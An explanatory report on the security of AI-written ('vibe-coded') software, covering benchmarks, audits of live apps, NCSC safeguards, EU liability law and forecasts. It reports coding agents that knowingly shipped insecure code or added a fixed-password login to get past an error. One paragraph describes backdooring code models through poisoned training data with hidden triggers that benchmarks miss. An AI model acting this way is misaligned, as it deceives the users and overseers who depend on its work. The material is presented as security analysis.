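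Reserving close review for risky changes could make expert review affordable for some vibe coders, who might pay someone to check the login system but not the page layout. But it is hard to tell which changes are risky. The nine lines that exposed a password in syft looked like ordinary settings, and letting members paste the address of a profile picture sounds just as routine. Sorting changes by subject might leave both with only the quick checks.

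An agent could sort the changes by risk, but if it overlooked a danger when it wrote the code, it might well classify the change as routine. Jha and colleagues also say that researchers still need to study whether risk-based review preserves productivity and whether developers bypass it.

### Why 99% can be too low

Small risks add up across a program, as in the earlier example with 20 places for a flaw. As an illustration for a larger project, suppose that 100 changes matter for security and that each is safe 99% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that all of them are safe is

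0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

so about 63% of such projects would contain at least one flaw. The same calculation with other made-up rates gives:

| Chance that each change is safe | Chance that all 100 are safe |
|---|---|
| 95% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 90% |
| 99.99% | 99% |

Review improves these odds, but how much depends on the share of flaws it catches. If a reviewer caught and fixed 70% of the flaws left by the agent whose changes are safe 99% of the time, 99.7% of changes would be safe and 74% of projects would have no flaws.

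Real failures are probably not independent. Sun and colleagues found that agents copy insecure methods from surrounding code, so one flaw makes similar ones more likely. In the extreme case, 99% of projects would have no flaws and every change in the other 1% would be unsafe. The average number of flaws would be the same as if failures were independent, but far more owners would have a safe program.

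Benchmark scores can't simply replace the made-up rates, because the hardest benchmarks don't use a random sample of ordinary changes. A tester would also need about 3,000 safe results in a row to be 95% confident that fewer than one change in 1,000 is unsafe. Even a perfect score on a random sample of 186 changes, the size of SusVibes, would show only that the failure rate was probably below 1.6%, and only for similar work.

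### What the UK's cybersecurity agency asked for

An agent that can't be reliable enough by itself needs other safeguards. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) described several in a blog post on 24 March 2026, the day its chief executive spoke on the same subject. According to Computer Weekly's *Cyber pros must grasp the vibe coding nettle, says NCSC chief*, the post called vibe coding an "intolerable risk" for many organisations at present, but also described "glimpses of a new paradigm". Infosecurity Magazine's *RSA Conference* identifies the author as Dave Chismon, the agency's chief technology officer for architecture, and lists six safeguards. The assessments in the right-hand column draw on the evidence in earlier sections and are not the NCSC's.

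| Safeguard | Progress by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Models that write secure code by default | Partial. The best models have improved but still leave out many defences unless someone asks for them. |
| Evidence of a model's origin, to rule out malicious backdoors | Little. Developers can sign a model's files, but a signature can't show that the model has no backdoor. |
| AI review of all code, whoever wrote it | Substantial, but not universal. Good tools exist, but people can't check and fix all the findings. |
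| Fixed rules that limit what code can do | Partial. Jha and colleagues find that such rules are possible but rarely in place. |
| Hosting platforms that contain the damage from bad code | Partial. Some platforms have added protections, but evidence of their effect is scarce. |
| Automated documentation, tests, fuzzing and threat models | Partial. Tools exist, but an expert still needs to check the threat models. |

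The fourth and fifth safeguards matter most when nobody reads the code, because they can work even if the agent has made a mistake. In its blog post, quoted in ITPro's *NCSC warns vibe coding poses a major risk to businesses*, the NCSC asked the industry what platforms could protect an organisation "even if the code running is of poor quality". It did not describe an existing product that does this.

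One of Chismon's examples is a list of the web addresses an application may contact, which AI could help maintain. For many apps, such a list would prevent server-side request forgery. It would be little use to the picture website, because its members paste addresses from all over the internet. As with a release gate, the agent must not be able to edit the list freely.

Training data poisoning is the main reason for the lack of progress on backdoors. Someone who controls part of a model's training data can teach it to write insecure code in response to a trigger. Jha and colleagues cite research in which something as ordinary as indentation served as the trigger. They say such backdoors are hard to find and even harder to remove, and that no practical method can erase one without weakening the model's general coding ability. A model with a backdoor could still score well on an ordinary security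 benchmark if the tests never included the trigger.

### Two standards of trust

People who say they would trust an agent's code may expect it to be no worse than human code, or they may expect it to be safe enough for its purpose.

The human standard is attractive because human code has many flaws. ITPro reports that NCSC research found the rate of defects per line of code has stayed broadly the same. None of the 44 professionals in the Copilot study wrote fully secure code. An agent might therefore match a typical programmer long before it stops making serious mistakes.

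Current benchmarks can't show whether agents' code is as secure as human programmers' code. Zhao and colleagues built every SusVibes task around code that human developers had first got wrong, so the original programmers would score close to zero. Claude Fable 5.2's score of 36.9% therefore doesn't show that it is better than human programmers in general. A fair comparison would give people and agents the same new tasks, with the same time and tools.

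It would also have to specify which people, and whether anyone reviews their work. A company's own code has often been reviewed, while a vibe coder may publish an agent's first working version. The NCSC thinks AI could lead some organisations to replace subscription software with "bespoke enough" programs built in-house, according to The Record. The comparison would then be with a commercial product whose supplier handles its security and maintenance.

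The second standard depends on who can reach the software, what it holds and how much harm a flaw could do. A few versions of the examples used so far show how much the answer can vary:

- A zip importer that runs only on its author's laptop and opens only the author's own archives hardly needs close review today. If it starts to accept files from strangers, the same code needs much stronger evidence.
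- A public picture website with no private data could reasonably go online without close review if its platform blocks internal requests, limits downloads and keeps the site separate from everything else. Some flaws would remain, but they could do less damage.
- A website with private albums also needs someone to confirm the access rules. Even an owner who can't read code can log in as a second member and try to open the first member's album. That would expose an obvious mistake, though not every way around the rule.
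- A hospital's patient records would need close review even if the agent made no more mistakes than a good programmer, because one leak could harm thousands of people.

The two standards can therefore conflict. A birthday quiz may be safe enough even if an expert would have written better code, while a hospital may find expert-level code too risky to use without further checks. The second standard is more useful for deciding whether to release a particular app, but it requires the owner to know what could go wrong, which many vibe coders don't.

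### Who answers for a flaw

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act also bases its standard on risk. Software products must have a level of security "appropriate" to their risks, as Kemper's *Bad vibes for vibe coding?* explains. The manufacturer must assess those risks, taking into account how people will use the product and what it needs to protect, and keep the assessment up to date. The product must also have no known exploitable vulnerabilities when it goes on sale.

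EU law allows AI-written code, but sellers can't pass responsibility for it to the agent. Manufacturers who sell in the EU bear the primary responsibility, wherever they are based, according to the law firm Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner (2025). A person who sells a vibe-coded app under their own name would normally be its manufacturer, even if they have never read its code.

The duties take effect in stages:

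| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 11 September 2026 | Manufacturers must report severe security incidents and vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting |
| 11 December 2027 | Most of the other duties, including the security requirements |

The first stage is already in force. The European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page says that a manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of an exploited vulnerability or a severe incident, and a full notification within 72 hours. A final report is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available for a vulnerability, or within a month for an incident. TechInformed reports that in July 2026 the Commission published non-binding guidance with 67 examples, use cases and flowcharts.

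Much vibe-coded software falls outside the Act. Kemper notes that the Act exempts hobby projects for personal use and generally doesn't cover cloud-based services. The picture website might therefore be exempt if people used it only in a browser. But if its owner also sold a phone app that depended on the server, the server could count as part of the product. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin, the Act covers remote data processing that supports a product's functions, but generally exempts code shared publicly without commercial intent.

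Kemper doubts that the Act will prevent many flaws, even in the products it covers. Most manufacturers will assess their own compliance, and a vibe coder could ask the agent to write the risk assessment and technical documents as well as the code. Those documents might look convincing even if the product was insecure, and the authorities might not notice until someone suffered harm. Products in higher-risk categories face stricter assessment, which may involve an outside body.

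Kemper therefore expects liability for damage to be the main legal remedy. EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to write a new Product Liability Directive into national law. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that the directive makes a company that sells an AI agent under its own brand liable, even without proof of fault, for harm to people but not for lost money. A customer who loses savings because of an agent's mistake might therefore have to rely on other laws or the contract.

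The EU proposed separate liability rules for AI but later withdrew them. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) discusses the gaps this left and the difficulty of dividing responsibility among the parties involved in an AI system. For a vibe-coded app, those could include the model's developer, the coding platform and the person who published the app. Members of the European Parliament disagree about whether to revive the proposal (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*).

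Existing security audits have a similar problem. Companies use standards such as ISO/IEC 27001 and SOC 2 to show customers that they manage security properly. Jha and colleagues point out that such standards generally assume that people write, review and approve changes. At L4 and L5, an auditor may find that nobody examined the code that caused a breach. Records of which agent made each change could help trace the cause, but regulators and standards bodies have not yet agreed on what evidence to require or who should be liable.

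## Could software in use become less safe while models improve?

Benchmarks measure how securely a model codes on chosen tasks. The safety of software in use also depends on how much of it there is, who maintains it and how quickly attackers work. Researchers have begun to study that safety more directly by auditing vibe-coded apps already online and tracing published vulnerabilities back to AI tools.

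### An audit of 200 live apps

Deng, Fan and Meng carried out the most detailed audit for *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*. They chose the apps as follows:

1. They searched GitHub for traces that Claude Code and the app-building platform Lovable leave in a project, and found 74,800 projects.
2. They removed projects that were very small, very large, poorly documented or not really applications, which left 38,078.
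3. They kept a project only if an AI had made the first commit, at least 90% of all commits and at least 90% of the lines of code. That left 9,041, of which 8,695 were web apps.
4. They found working public sites for 984 of the web apps and picked 200 of these at random.

Two AI agents then each searched every app twice, with different security instructions each time, and produced 11,150 reports. Merging duplicates and removing flaws that people had introduced left 2,125. Another agent checked whether an attacker could exploit each flaw, including by sending harmless test requests to the live site, and passed on 1,287. Two of the researchers reviewed those separately and kept the 1,186 that both judged exploitable.

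At least one vulnerability turned up in 182 of the 200 apps (91%), and the average was about six per app. Deng and colleagues rated 18% of the vulnerabilities as critical and another 47% as high severity. Broken access control affected 64% of the apps, injection flaws 54%, and failures to identify users properly 52%. One app, built for a healthcare provider, exposed a large amount of customer information and had a second flaw that let an attacker take full control of its server.

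The agents probably didn't miss many flaws that a human expert would have found. Two outside researchers reviewed 20 apps without seeing the agents' results and found nothing the agents had missed. The same method also found 96% of the known flaws in Juice Shop, a deliberately vulnerable online shop.

Deng and colleagues then read the code, its comments and its history to work out how each vulnerability arose.

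| Cause | Share of vulnerabilities | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A security rule that nobody stated | 55.5% | A page displays text from another site without making it harmless first |
| A design meant for a demonstration | 14.7% | The app "encrypts" login tokens with a code that anyone can reverse |
| A protection added in only some places | 9.3% | New parts of the app check for a key, but 11 older parts don't |
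| A bug fix that weakened security | 8.4% | To get around a login error, the agent adds a second login with a fixed password |
| A step left to the user | 6.1% | The owner uploads database backups to a public GitHub project |
| Temporary code that the agent never finished | 4.2% | The app logs people in without checking their passwords |
| A hallucination | 1.1% | The code calls an encryption function that doesn't exist, then carries on without it |
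| An insecure instruction | 0.8% | The project's instructions say to hide a secret key with a simple letter-shifting cipher |

The largest group of vulnerabilities matches the benchmark results, in which agents left out protections that the request didn't mention. But about 22% came from incomplete changes, careless bug fixes and forgotten temporary code. These build up over many rounds of work, so benchmarks that set one task at a time are likely to miss them.

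The audit can't show whether vibe-coded apps are less secure than apps written by people, because it included no human-written apps. The paper cites figures from OWASP, a software security non-profit, which found broken access control in only 3.74% of applications. According to the paper, these figures shouldn't be compared directly with the audit's, since OWASP's data cover different applications and come from different detection methods.

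The sample leaves out closed-source apps and projects whose owners removed the traces of AI. Commercial apps may get more testing, so 91% could be too high for them. On the other hand, Deng and colleagues excluded the smallest projects, and among the apps they audited, smaller ones had more vulnerabilities per line of code.

### Would a better model have avoided the same flaws?

Deng and colleagues also tested whether newer models would repeat the mistakes. They took 70 of the vulnerabilities, restored each project to its state before the flaw appeared, and asked an agent to build the same feature. They varied the model, the request and the agent's instructions, and ran each combination three times, for 1,680 runs.

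| Setup | Runs that recreated the flaw |
|---|---|
| Short request, GPT-5.6 Terra (the middle model) | 25.7% |
| Same request, GPT-5.6 Luna (weaker) | 39.5% |
| Same request, GPT-5.6 Sol (stronger) | 26.2% |
| Terra, told that the code should be ready for production | 11.0% |
| Terra, with added security instructions | 11.9% |
| Terra, given a detailed technical request | 45.7% |

Moving from the weakest model to the middle one helped about as much as adding security instructions, but moving from the middle model to the strongest made no difference. The detailed request made the results much worse, apparently because the agent followed the technical instructions in it literally and used its own judgement less. In about a fifth of the runs that recreated a flaw, the agent had recognised the risk and delivered the insecure code anyway.

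All 70 cases given to GPT-5.6 Terra were ones where the original agent had failed. Agents are inconsistent, and in 22% of the combinations of flaw and setup, three identical runs gave different outcomes. The original agent might also have avoided many of the flaws on a second attempt, so we can't conclude that GPT-5.6 Terra avoids three-quarters of the flaws that earlier agents introduced. Rerunning the original models would show how much of the difference was progress, but Deng and colleagues didn't do so.

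### Apps that anyone can open

Some vibe-coded apps expose data without any attack. Axios' *AI vibe-coding apps leak sensitive data* (2026) reports that the Israeli security firm RedAccess found 380,000 publicly accessible apps and other assets made with tools from Lovable, Base44, Replit and Netlify. About 5,000 of them contained sensitive corporate data. Axios opened several exposed apps, including one that contained a shipping company's information about expected vessels.

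PPC Land's *Vibe coded apps are exposing corporate and personal data*, which summarises a WIRED report on the same research, instead reports that more than 5,000 apps had essentially no security controls and that close to 2,000 of these appeared to expose private data. Depending on the account, between 0.5% and 1.3% of the 380,000 assets revealed something sensitive.

These percentages are far below 91% because RedAccess was looking for a much narrower problem. It wouldn't count an app as a leak if the app had no login page and no private data, or if it leaked data only when attacked. The sample is also biased because, according to Shadow AI Watch, RedAccess found the apps through Google and Bing searches, which would miss any that the search engines hadn't listed.

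A better coding model might not have prevented many of these leaks. RedAccess told Axios that some of the tools made apps public unless the user changed a setting. Even if an agent wrote perfect code for an internal company app, the platform would still make the app public. Making apps private by default would help immediately, whatever model the platform used.

### Published vulnerabilities traced to AI

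A third source of evidence is the public record of vulnerabilities. The Vibe Security Radar, a project at the Georgia Institute of Technology, tries to identify which of them came from AI-written code. Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* reports that the project found six such vulnerabilities among those disclosed in January 2026, 15 in February and 35 in March. The project's dashboard, Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar*, listed 78 cases between May 2025 and 24 March 2026, 43 of them rated high or critical.

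The project starts with a published vulnerability and finds the commit that fixed it. Software then traces the repaired lines back to the commit that introduced the flaw and searches that commit for an AI tool's signature, such as a note naming Claude as co-author. Finally, an AI model judges whether that commit caused the vulnerability.

This method misses many cases. According to Vibe Security Radar, it can't detect tools that leave no signature, and it covers only vulnerabilities with a public fix. Only 24% of the 46,831 security advisories the dashboard had scanned came with a fix. Hanqing Zhao, the project's founder, estimates that the true number of cases is five to ten times higher. The main example is OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant with more than 300 security advisories. Its developers relied heavily on vibe coding but removed most of the signatures, so Vibe Security Radar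 could confirm only about 20 cases.

One program can greatly affect the count. OpenClaw accounted for more than a quarter of the 74 cases confirmed when Hanqing Zhao gave that estimate. In one of OpenClaw's cases, its web search followed redirects to internal addresses, which is a version of the picture website's flaw.

The rise from six to 35 doesn't show that AI-written code got worse, for at least three reasons:

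- Agents were writing more code. Hanqing Zhao told Infosecurity Magazine that Claude Code alone made over 4% of public commits on GitHub in one month, and that the share was climbing.
- People were looking harder. A vulnerability enters the record only when someone finds and reports it, and AI tools have made that much easier. A higher count can therefore mean that more flaws are getting fixed.
- The month of disclosure isn't the month in which an agent wrote the code, so a flaw published in March may come from a much older model.

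Dividing the number of vulnerabilities traced to AI-written code by the number of all published vulnerabilities does not give AI's share. In The Register's *Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure*, Hanqing Zhao calls the AI count a lower bound, not a ratio, because the remaining cases include code that nobody could identify as AI-written.

Without reliable labels showing which flaws and repairs came from agents, nobody can tell whether agents are adding vulnerabilities to public software faster than they are removing them. *Agent or Human?* (2026) tests whether software can recognise an agent's commits after someone has removed the signatures. *Agents on the Patch Path* (2026) looks for AI signatures in the commits that repair published vulnerabilities, but has to treat the matches as candidates because signatures are unreliable.

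Some widely shared statistics are even less reliable. In a survey by the security company Aikido, reported by ITPro, one in five heads of security said that AI-generated code had caused a major incident. *The VibeSec Reckoning* attributes a different claim to Aikido, that AI-generated code causes one in five enterprise breaches. The same article cites a report by the security company Black Duck in which the average number of vulnerabilities per codebase rose 107% in one year. That rise could partly reflect larger codebases and better detection rather than worse code.

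### When code grows faster than it improves

Suppose that the amount of code in use doubles while the number of flaws per line falls by a third. The total number of flaws is the amount of code multiplied by the flaws per line, so it changes by a factor of

2 × ⅔ = 4⁄3

If the amount of code doubles while the number of flaws per line falls by a third, the total number of flaws rises by a third, even though the average line is safer. To keep the total from rising, the flaw rate must fall by at least half when the amount of code doubles, two-thirds when it triples, and 90% when it grows tenfold.

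Richard Horne, chief executive of the UK's NCSC, used similar figures in March 2026, when he said that defects per line had stayed roughly constant while the code in a typical system doubled every 42 months. At that pace code grows by about 22% a year, so defects per line would have to fall by about 18% a year to keep the total number of defects from rising.

Both figures come from older research that the NCSC collected. The NCSC's *A method to assess 'forgivable' vs 'unforgivable' vulnerabilities* takes the doubling time from a 2017 study, which predates coding agents. The paper's table of defect rates rises from 0.5 per thousand lines in 1986 to 1 in 2019, although the sources may have counted defects differently. It also covers defects of every kind, most of which have nothing to do with security, so it can't serve as a human baseline for the vulnerabilities that Deng and colleagues found.

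The doubling time describes how individual systems grow, but vibe coding also adds new ones. Deng and colleagues cite Lovable's report of more than 100,000 new apps a day in early 2026. In their GitHub collection, about 11% of projects had a working public site. If the same share applied to Lovable's output, which is far from certain, the platform would add about 11,000 public apps a day.

Some models have improved enough to offset a large increase in the number of programs people produce with them. In tests by Santos de Moura and colleagues, the share of programs that worked but were insecure fell by about two-thirds between GPT-4o and GPT-5. Users could then produce about three times as many programs without increasing the number that work but are insecure. The much smaller drop for Google's models would offset growth of only about 11%.

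The flaw rate may also depend on existing code. Sun and colleagues warn that each vulnerability can become a template for new ones, because agents copy methods from the projects they work on. If so, agents could keep adding the same flaw to a fast-growing project that started out insecure, even after its owner switches to a better model.

A total of this kind is still a poor measure of harm. *AI and Secure Code Generation* (Aitel and Geer, 2025) distinguishes hazards from risks. A flaw is a hazard, and it becomes a risk only if an attacker can reach and exploit it. A vibe-coded app can also replace older software instead of adding to it, in which case it should be compared with the program it replaced.

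### Finding and fixing flaws faster

The number of flaws open to attack at any moment also depends on how long each one lasts. If flaws arrive at a steady rate, the number open is the number of new flaws per month multiplied by the average number of months that each stays open. With made-up figures:

| | New flaws per month | Average months open | Flaws open at any time |
|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 100 | 6 | 600 |
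| Twice the flaws, same repair speed | 200 | 6 | 1,200 |
| Twice the flaws, faster repair | 200 | 2 | 400 |

In the last row, software in use has become safer by this measure even though developers introduce twice as many flaws. Faster repair could therefore make up for a lot of extra code.

Repair has been slow. At a conference in August 2024, Chris Wysopal, a co-founder of Veracode, said that only about 20% of applications fixed more than 10% of their security flaws a month on average, according to SC Media's *AI will create a tidal wave of buggy vulnerable software* (2024). Even an application that fixed 10% of its remaining flaws every month would still have 28% of today's flaws after a year.

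Many vibe-coded apps may never be repaired. In the GitHub collection, the median time between a project's first and last commit was 8.4 days, and two-thirds of the projects spanned 30 days or less. Some owners may have resumed work after the researchers collected the data. But an app that nobody maintains won't benefit from better tools for finding flaws unless the hosting platform runs them.

Attackers can use AI too, and it may speed them up more than it speeds up the people installing fixes. Suppose an owner needs ten days to install a fix and an attacker needs twenty days to exploit the flaw. The fix is in place ten days before the attacker is ready. If AI cuts the owner's time to five days and the attacker's to two, the owner is exposed for three days despite working twice as fast. Sky News' *UK's top cybersecurity chief warns against AI threats* (2026) quotes Horne as saying that the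 time for applying critical patches is "coming down to minutes". The *Security Minister's speech to CYBERUK 2026* (2026) says that AI finds vulnerabilities in critical systems faster than human teams can patch them.

A repair can even help attackers. Aitel and Geer argue that AI can read a patch and quickly work out what was wrong with the old version, so every patch effectively reveals a vulnerability that attackers can use against anyone who hasn't installed it. The risk is lower for browsers that update themselves than for an app that depends on an old copy of a library.

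These effects could make some software safer and other software less safe. Firefox has a team to fix its bugs and can send updates to its users. The owner of an abandoned booking app may not know that it has a flaw, while an attacker's agent can check thousands of such apps cheaply. Before AI, many of these apps would have been too obscure to be worth a skilled attacker's time.

### Forecasts of a flood of flaws

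In several published forecasts, the amount of code grows faster than its quality improves. The research firm Gartner predicts that people without programming training who build apps from prompts will increase software defects by 2,500% by 2028, which means 26 times as many defects. That would require 26 times as much code if the defect rate stayed the same, or 52 times as much if agents halved it. At the growth rate that the NCSC cites, code would increase by only about 80% in three years.

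The NCSC's figure predates vibe coding, so it doesn't prove Gartner wrong. But Gartner's forecast covers defects in general, and many of the extra ones would be in small apps that hardly anyone uses. The forecast would be wrong if defects, counted the same way at the start and the end, rose much less than predicted. Without an agreed starting count, people could still dispute the result in 2029.

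Wysopal's 2024 talk also predicted a flood of vulnerable software. Wysopal reasoned that models write code the way developers do, that developers don't write secure code, and that organisations were already too slow to fix their existing flaws. By October 2026, in *Why AI coding is widening the software security gap* (2026), Wysopal was arguing that the security gap had grown. Later evidence supports the prediction of a flood, at least for the volume of software and the many flaws in vibe-coded apps. The assumption that models would keep coding like ordinary developers looks weaker, because the best models now leave out fewer protections than those of 2024 did. A sustained fall in the number of serious, unfixed flaws across a fixed set of applications would count against the forecast, provided the search for flaws remained as thorough.

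### Does security follow general ability?

Forecasters also disagree about whether secure coding will improve as models become more capable. In early 2026, Veracode's chief technology officer argued in TechRadar's *AI models can't fully understand security* that models never will fully understand it. The article gives these reasons:

- Models predict text and can't grasp ideas such as risk.
- They can't hold enough of a large program in memory to know which data is dangerous.
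- Their training data mixes secure and insecure code without labels.
- They don't separate instructions from data, so an attacker can hide commands in ordinary input.

The first two reasons are less convincing now. A GPT-5 tool predicted most of the known vulnerabilities in Adamov and colleagues' tests, although the article says that models can't reason about threat models. Models have since found thousands of confirmed flaws in large, mature programs. The third reason describes how companies have trained models, which they can change. The fourth is a real weakness of agents, but it concerns attacks on the model more than the model's ability to write a safe database query.

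The article also relies on the lack of progress in Veracode's tests, but the company's October 2026 update showed a gain. In *AI-generated code is still frequently failing security checks*, Fadilpašić (2026) summed up that update as slow progress.

The article claims that models will never "fully understand" security, but it doesn't define full understanding, so no result could disprove the claim. A more practical claim is that nobody can rely on models to write secure code. A model would disprove that if, without any security reminder, it wrote code for a large set of new, realistic tasks and the code failed under attack rarely enough for its intended use. No model has come close to that in the published tests.

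In June 2025, Aitel, who had recently joined OpenAI, and Geer, a veteran security researcher, wrote that experts no longer knew whether AI code was safer than human code, riskier, or just vulnerable in different ways. But they expected models to keep getting better at security analysis, and suggested that models might soon write their own threat models and specifications.

That suggestion proved right within a year, when Codex Security began writing threat models for existing projects. Aitel and Geer were too cautious about how soon AI could judge whether an attacker could really exploit a flaw. They described this as firmly beyond the AI of the time, but by 2026 agents were routinely building working attacks to confirm their findings.

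Their most useful question for the long run is whether flaws are sparse or dense. Removing one serious flaw makes a noticeable difference in a program that has six, but almost none in a program that has 6,000, because attackers will find others. A better bug-finding model therefore makes software much safer if flaws are sparse, but if they are dense, it mostly adds to the list of known flaws. One way to find out would be to search the same programs repeatedly with better and better models, which should eventually find few new flaws if flaws are sparse. The totals on Anthropic's dashboard rose through 2026, but they don't show whether flaws are sparse or dense, because they combine results from many projects and several models.

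Aitel and Geer also expected people to lose track of why an AI classifies something as a threat. An owner would find this hard to notice from vulnerability counts alone, since the count could fall either because the software had become safer or because the AI was leaving out flaws it rated as unimportant.

### Will anyone pay for it?

Even a model that could write secure code might not do so without an incentive. Veracode says in *AI, Application Security, and the Illusion of Control* that AI isn't "bad at security" and blames misaligned incentives: developers rarely ask for security, and training rarely rewards it. This is hard to reconcile with the claim by Veracode's technology chief that the limits are fundamental. The experiments with security reminders favour the incentive explanation, but most of the code was still insecure after a reminder, so incentives can't be the whole problem.

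The same difficulty existed before AI. Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, said that companies that build resilient products don't get the full reward for it, according to ITPro's *NCSC CTO says what everyone is thinking about software security*. Buyers can see a new feature but usually not a missing access check. A vibe coder choosing between two platforms has the same problem, and the more secure one may seem worse if its restrictions break the app.

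In a speech on 24 March 2026, Horne called vibe coding a huge opportunity to disrupt "manually produced software that is consistently vulnerable". The reasoning is that human-written software has been insecure for decades, so well-trained tools could do better. But Horne expects "a net positive for security" only if the industry quickly develops safeguards and trains its tools not to introduce vulnerabilities, Infosecurity Magazine reports. The NCSC's Dave Chismon went further the same day, imagining a future in which AI-written code is more tightly restricted by default than the best commercial products.

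Horne's forecast is hard to test because it depends on the industry adopting the safeguards. If software gets less safe, a supporter can say that the industry never adopted them. A fair test would compare platforms that adopted the safeguards with similar platforms that didn't. It would count against Horne's forecast if apps on the platforms with safeguards still had as many serious breaches per user.

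In April, Horne applied the same reasoning to AI that finds vulnerabilities. ADS Group's *UK urged to take AI cyber threats seriously* quotes a speech saying AI could be "a net positive for cyber defence" if people embrace, secure and shape it. Digital Watch's *UK's NCSC chief warns frontier AI will speed up cybersecurity threats* similarly reports that attacks will become easier, faster and cheaper in the near term, but that the long-term effect could be positive if technology suppliers use the new tools themselves. TechRadar's *Mythos and friends could be a net positive for UK cyber security* adds Horne's argument that AI quickly exposes weak basic security, which gives defenders a chance to get ahead.

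AI laboratories also expect defenders to gain in the long run. One good reason to expect this is that a software maker can search its code for vulnerabilities before release, with full access to the design, and one repair can protect every customer. But the laboratories sell the tools defenders would use, so they have an interest in this forecast. The forecast also depends on somebody paying for the search and on customers receiving the repair. As of November 2026, maintainers had not patched most of the vulnerabilities Anthropic had reported to them, and many vibe-coded apps have no maintainer.

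The forecast would look wrong if, over several years, attackers exploited a growing share of vulnerabilities before users received a fix. A few bad months wouldn't refute it, because Horne and the laboratories both allow for a difficult transition. Since none of them says when defenders should be ahead, even a very long transition might not refute it.

### Have these forecasts been too cautious about AI?

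Forecasts of AI progress have often been too low. In October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of them in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts did so by less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd, who expected faster progress than most, had predicted a score of 32% on the FrontierMath benchmark by the end of 2026, but models reached 94% by September.

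This is a reason to distrust forecasts that assume models can't do something. Veracode's "never" is the clearest example, and Aitel and Geer's doubts about judging exploits were out of date within a year. A forecast for 2028 that assumes agents will keep missing the protections they miss today could be wrong for the same reason.

But Todd scored forecasts about AI's abilities and commercial growth, not about the security of software in use. A forecast that secure coding would keep pace with general ability would have been too optimistic for the year to July 2026, when Veracode's average barely moved. The security of software in use also depends on how soon owners install patches, whether platforms change their defaults and whether buyers pay for security. These are decisions made by people and institutions, which may not speed up when models do.

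If forecasters have underestimated AI in general, they have probably also underestimated attackers' tools and the amount of new code. Todd found that they also underestimated AI companies' revenue, which suggests that people adopted the tools faster than expected. Correcting for the error would mean expecting better code, more code and faster attacks, which together could make software more or less secure.
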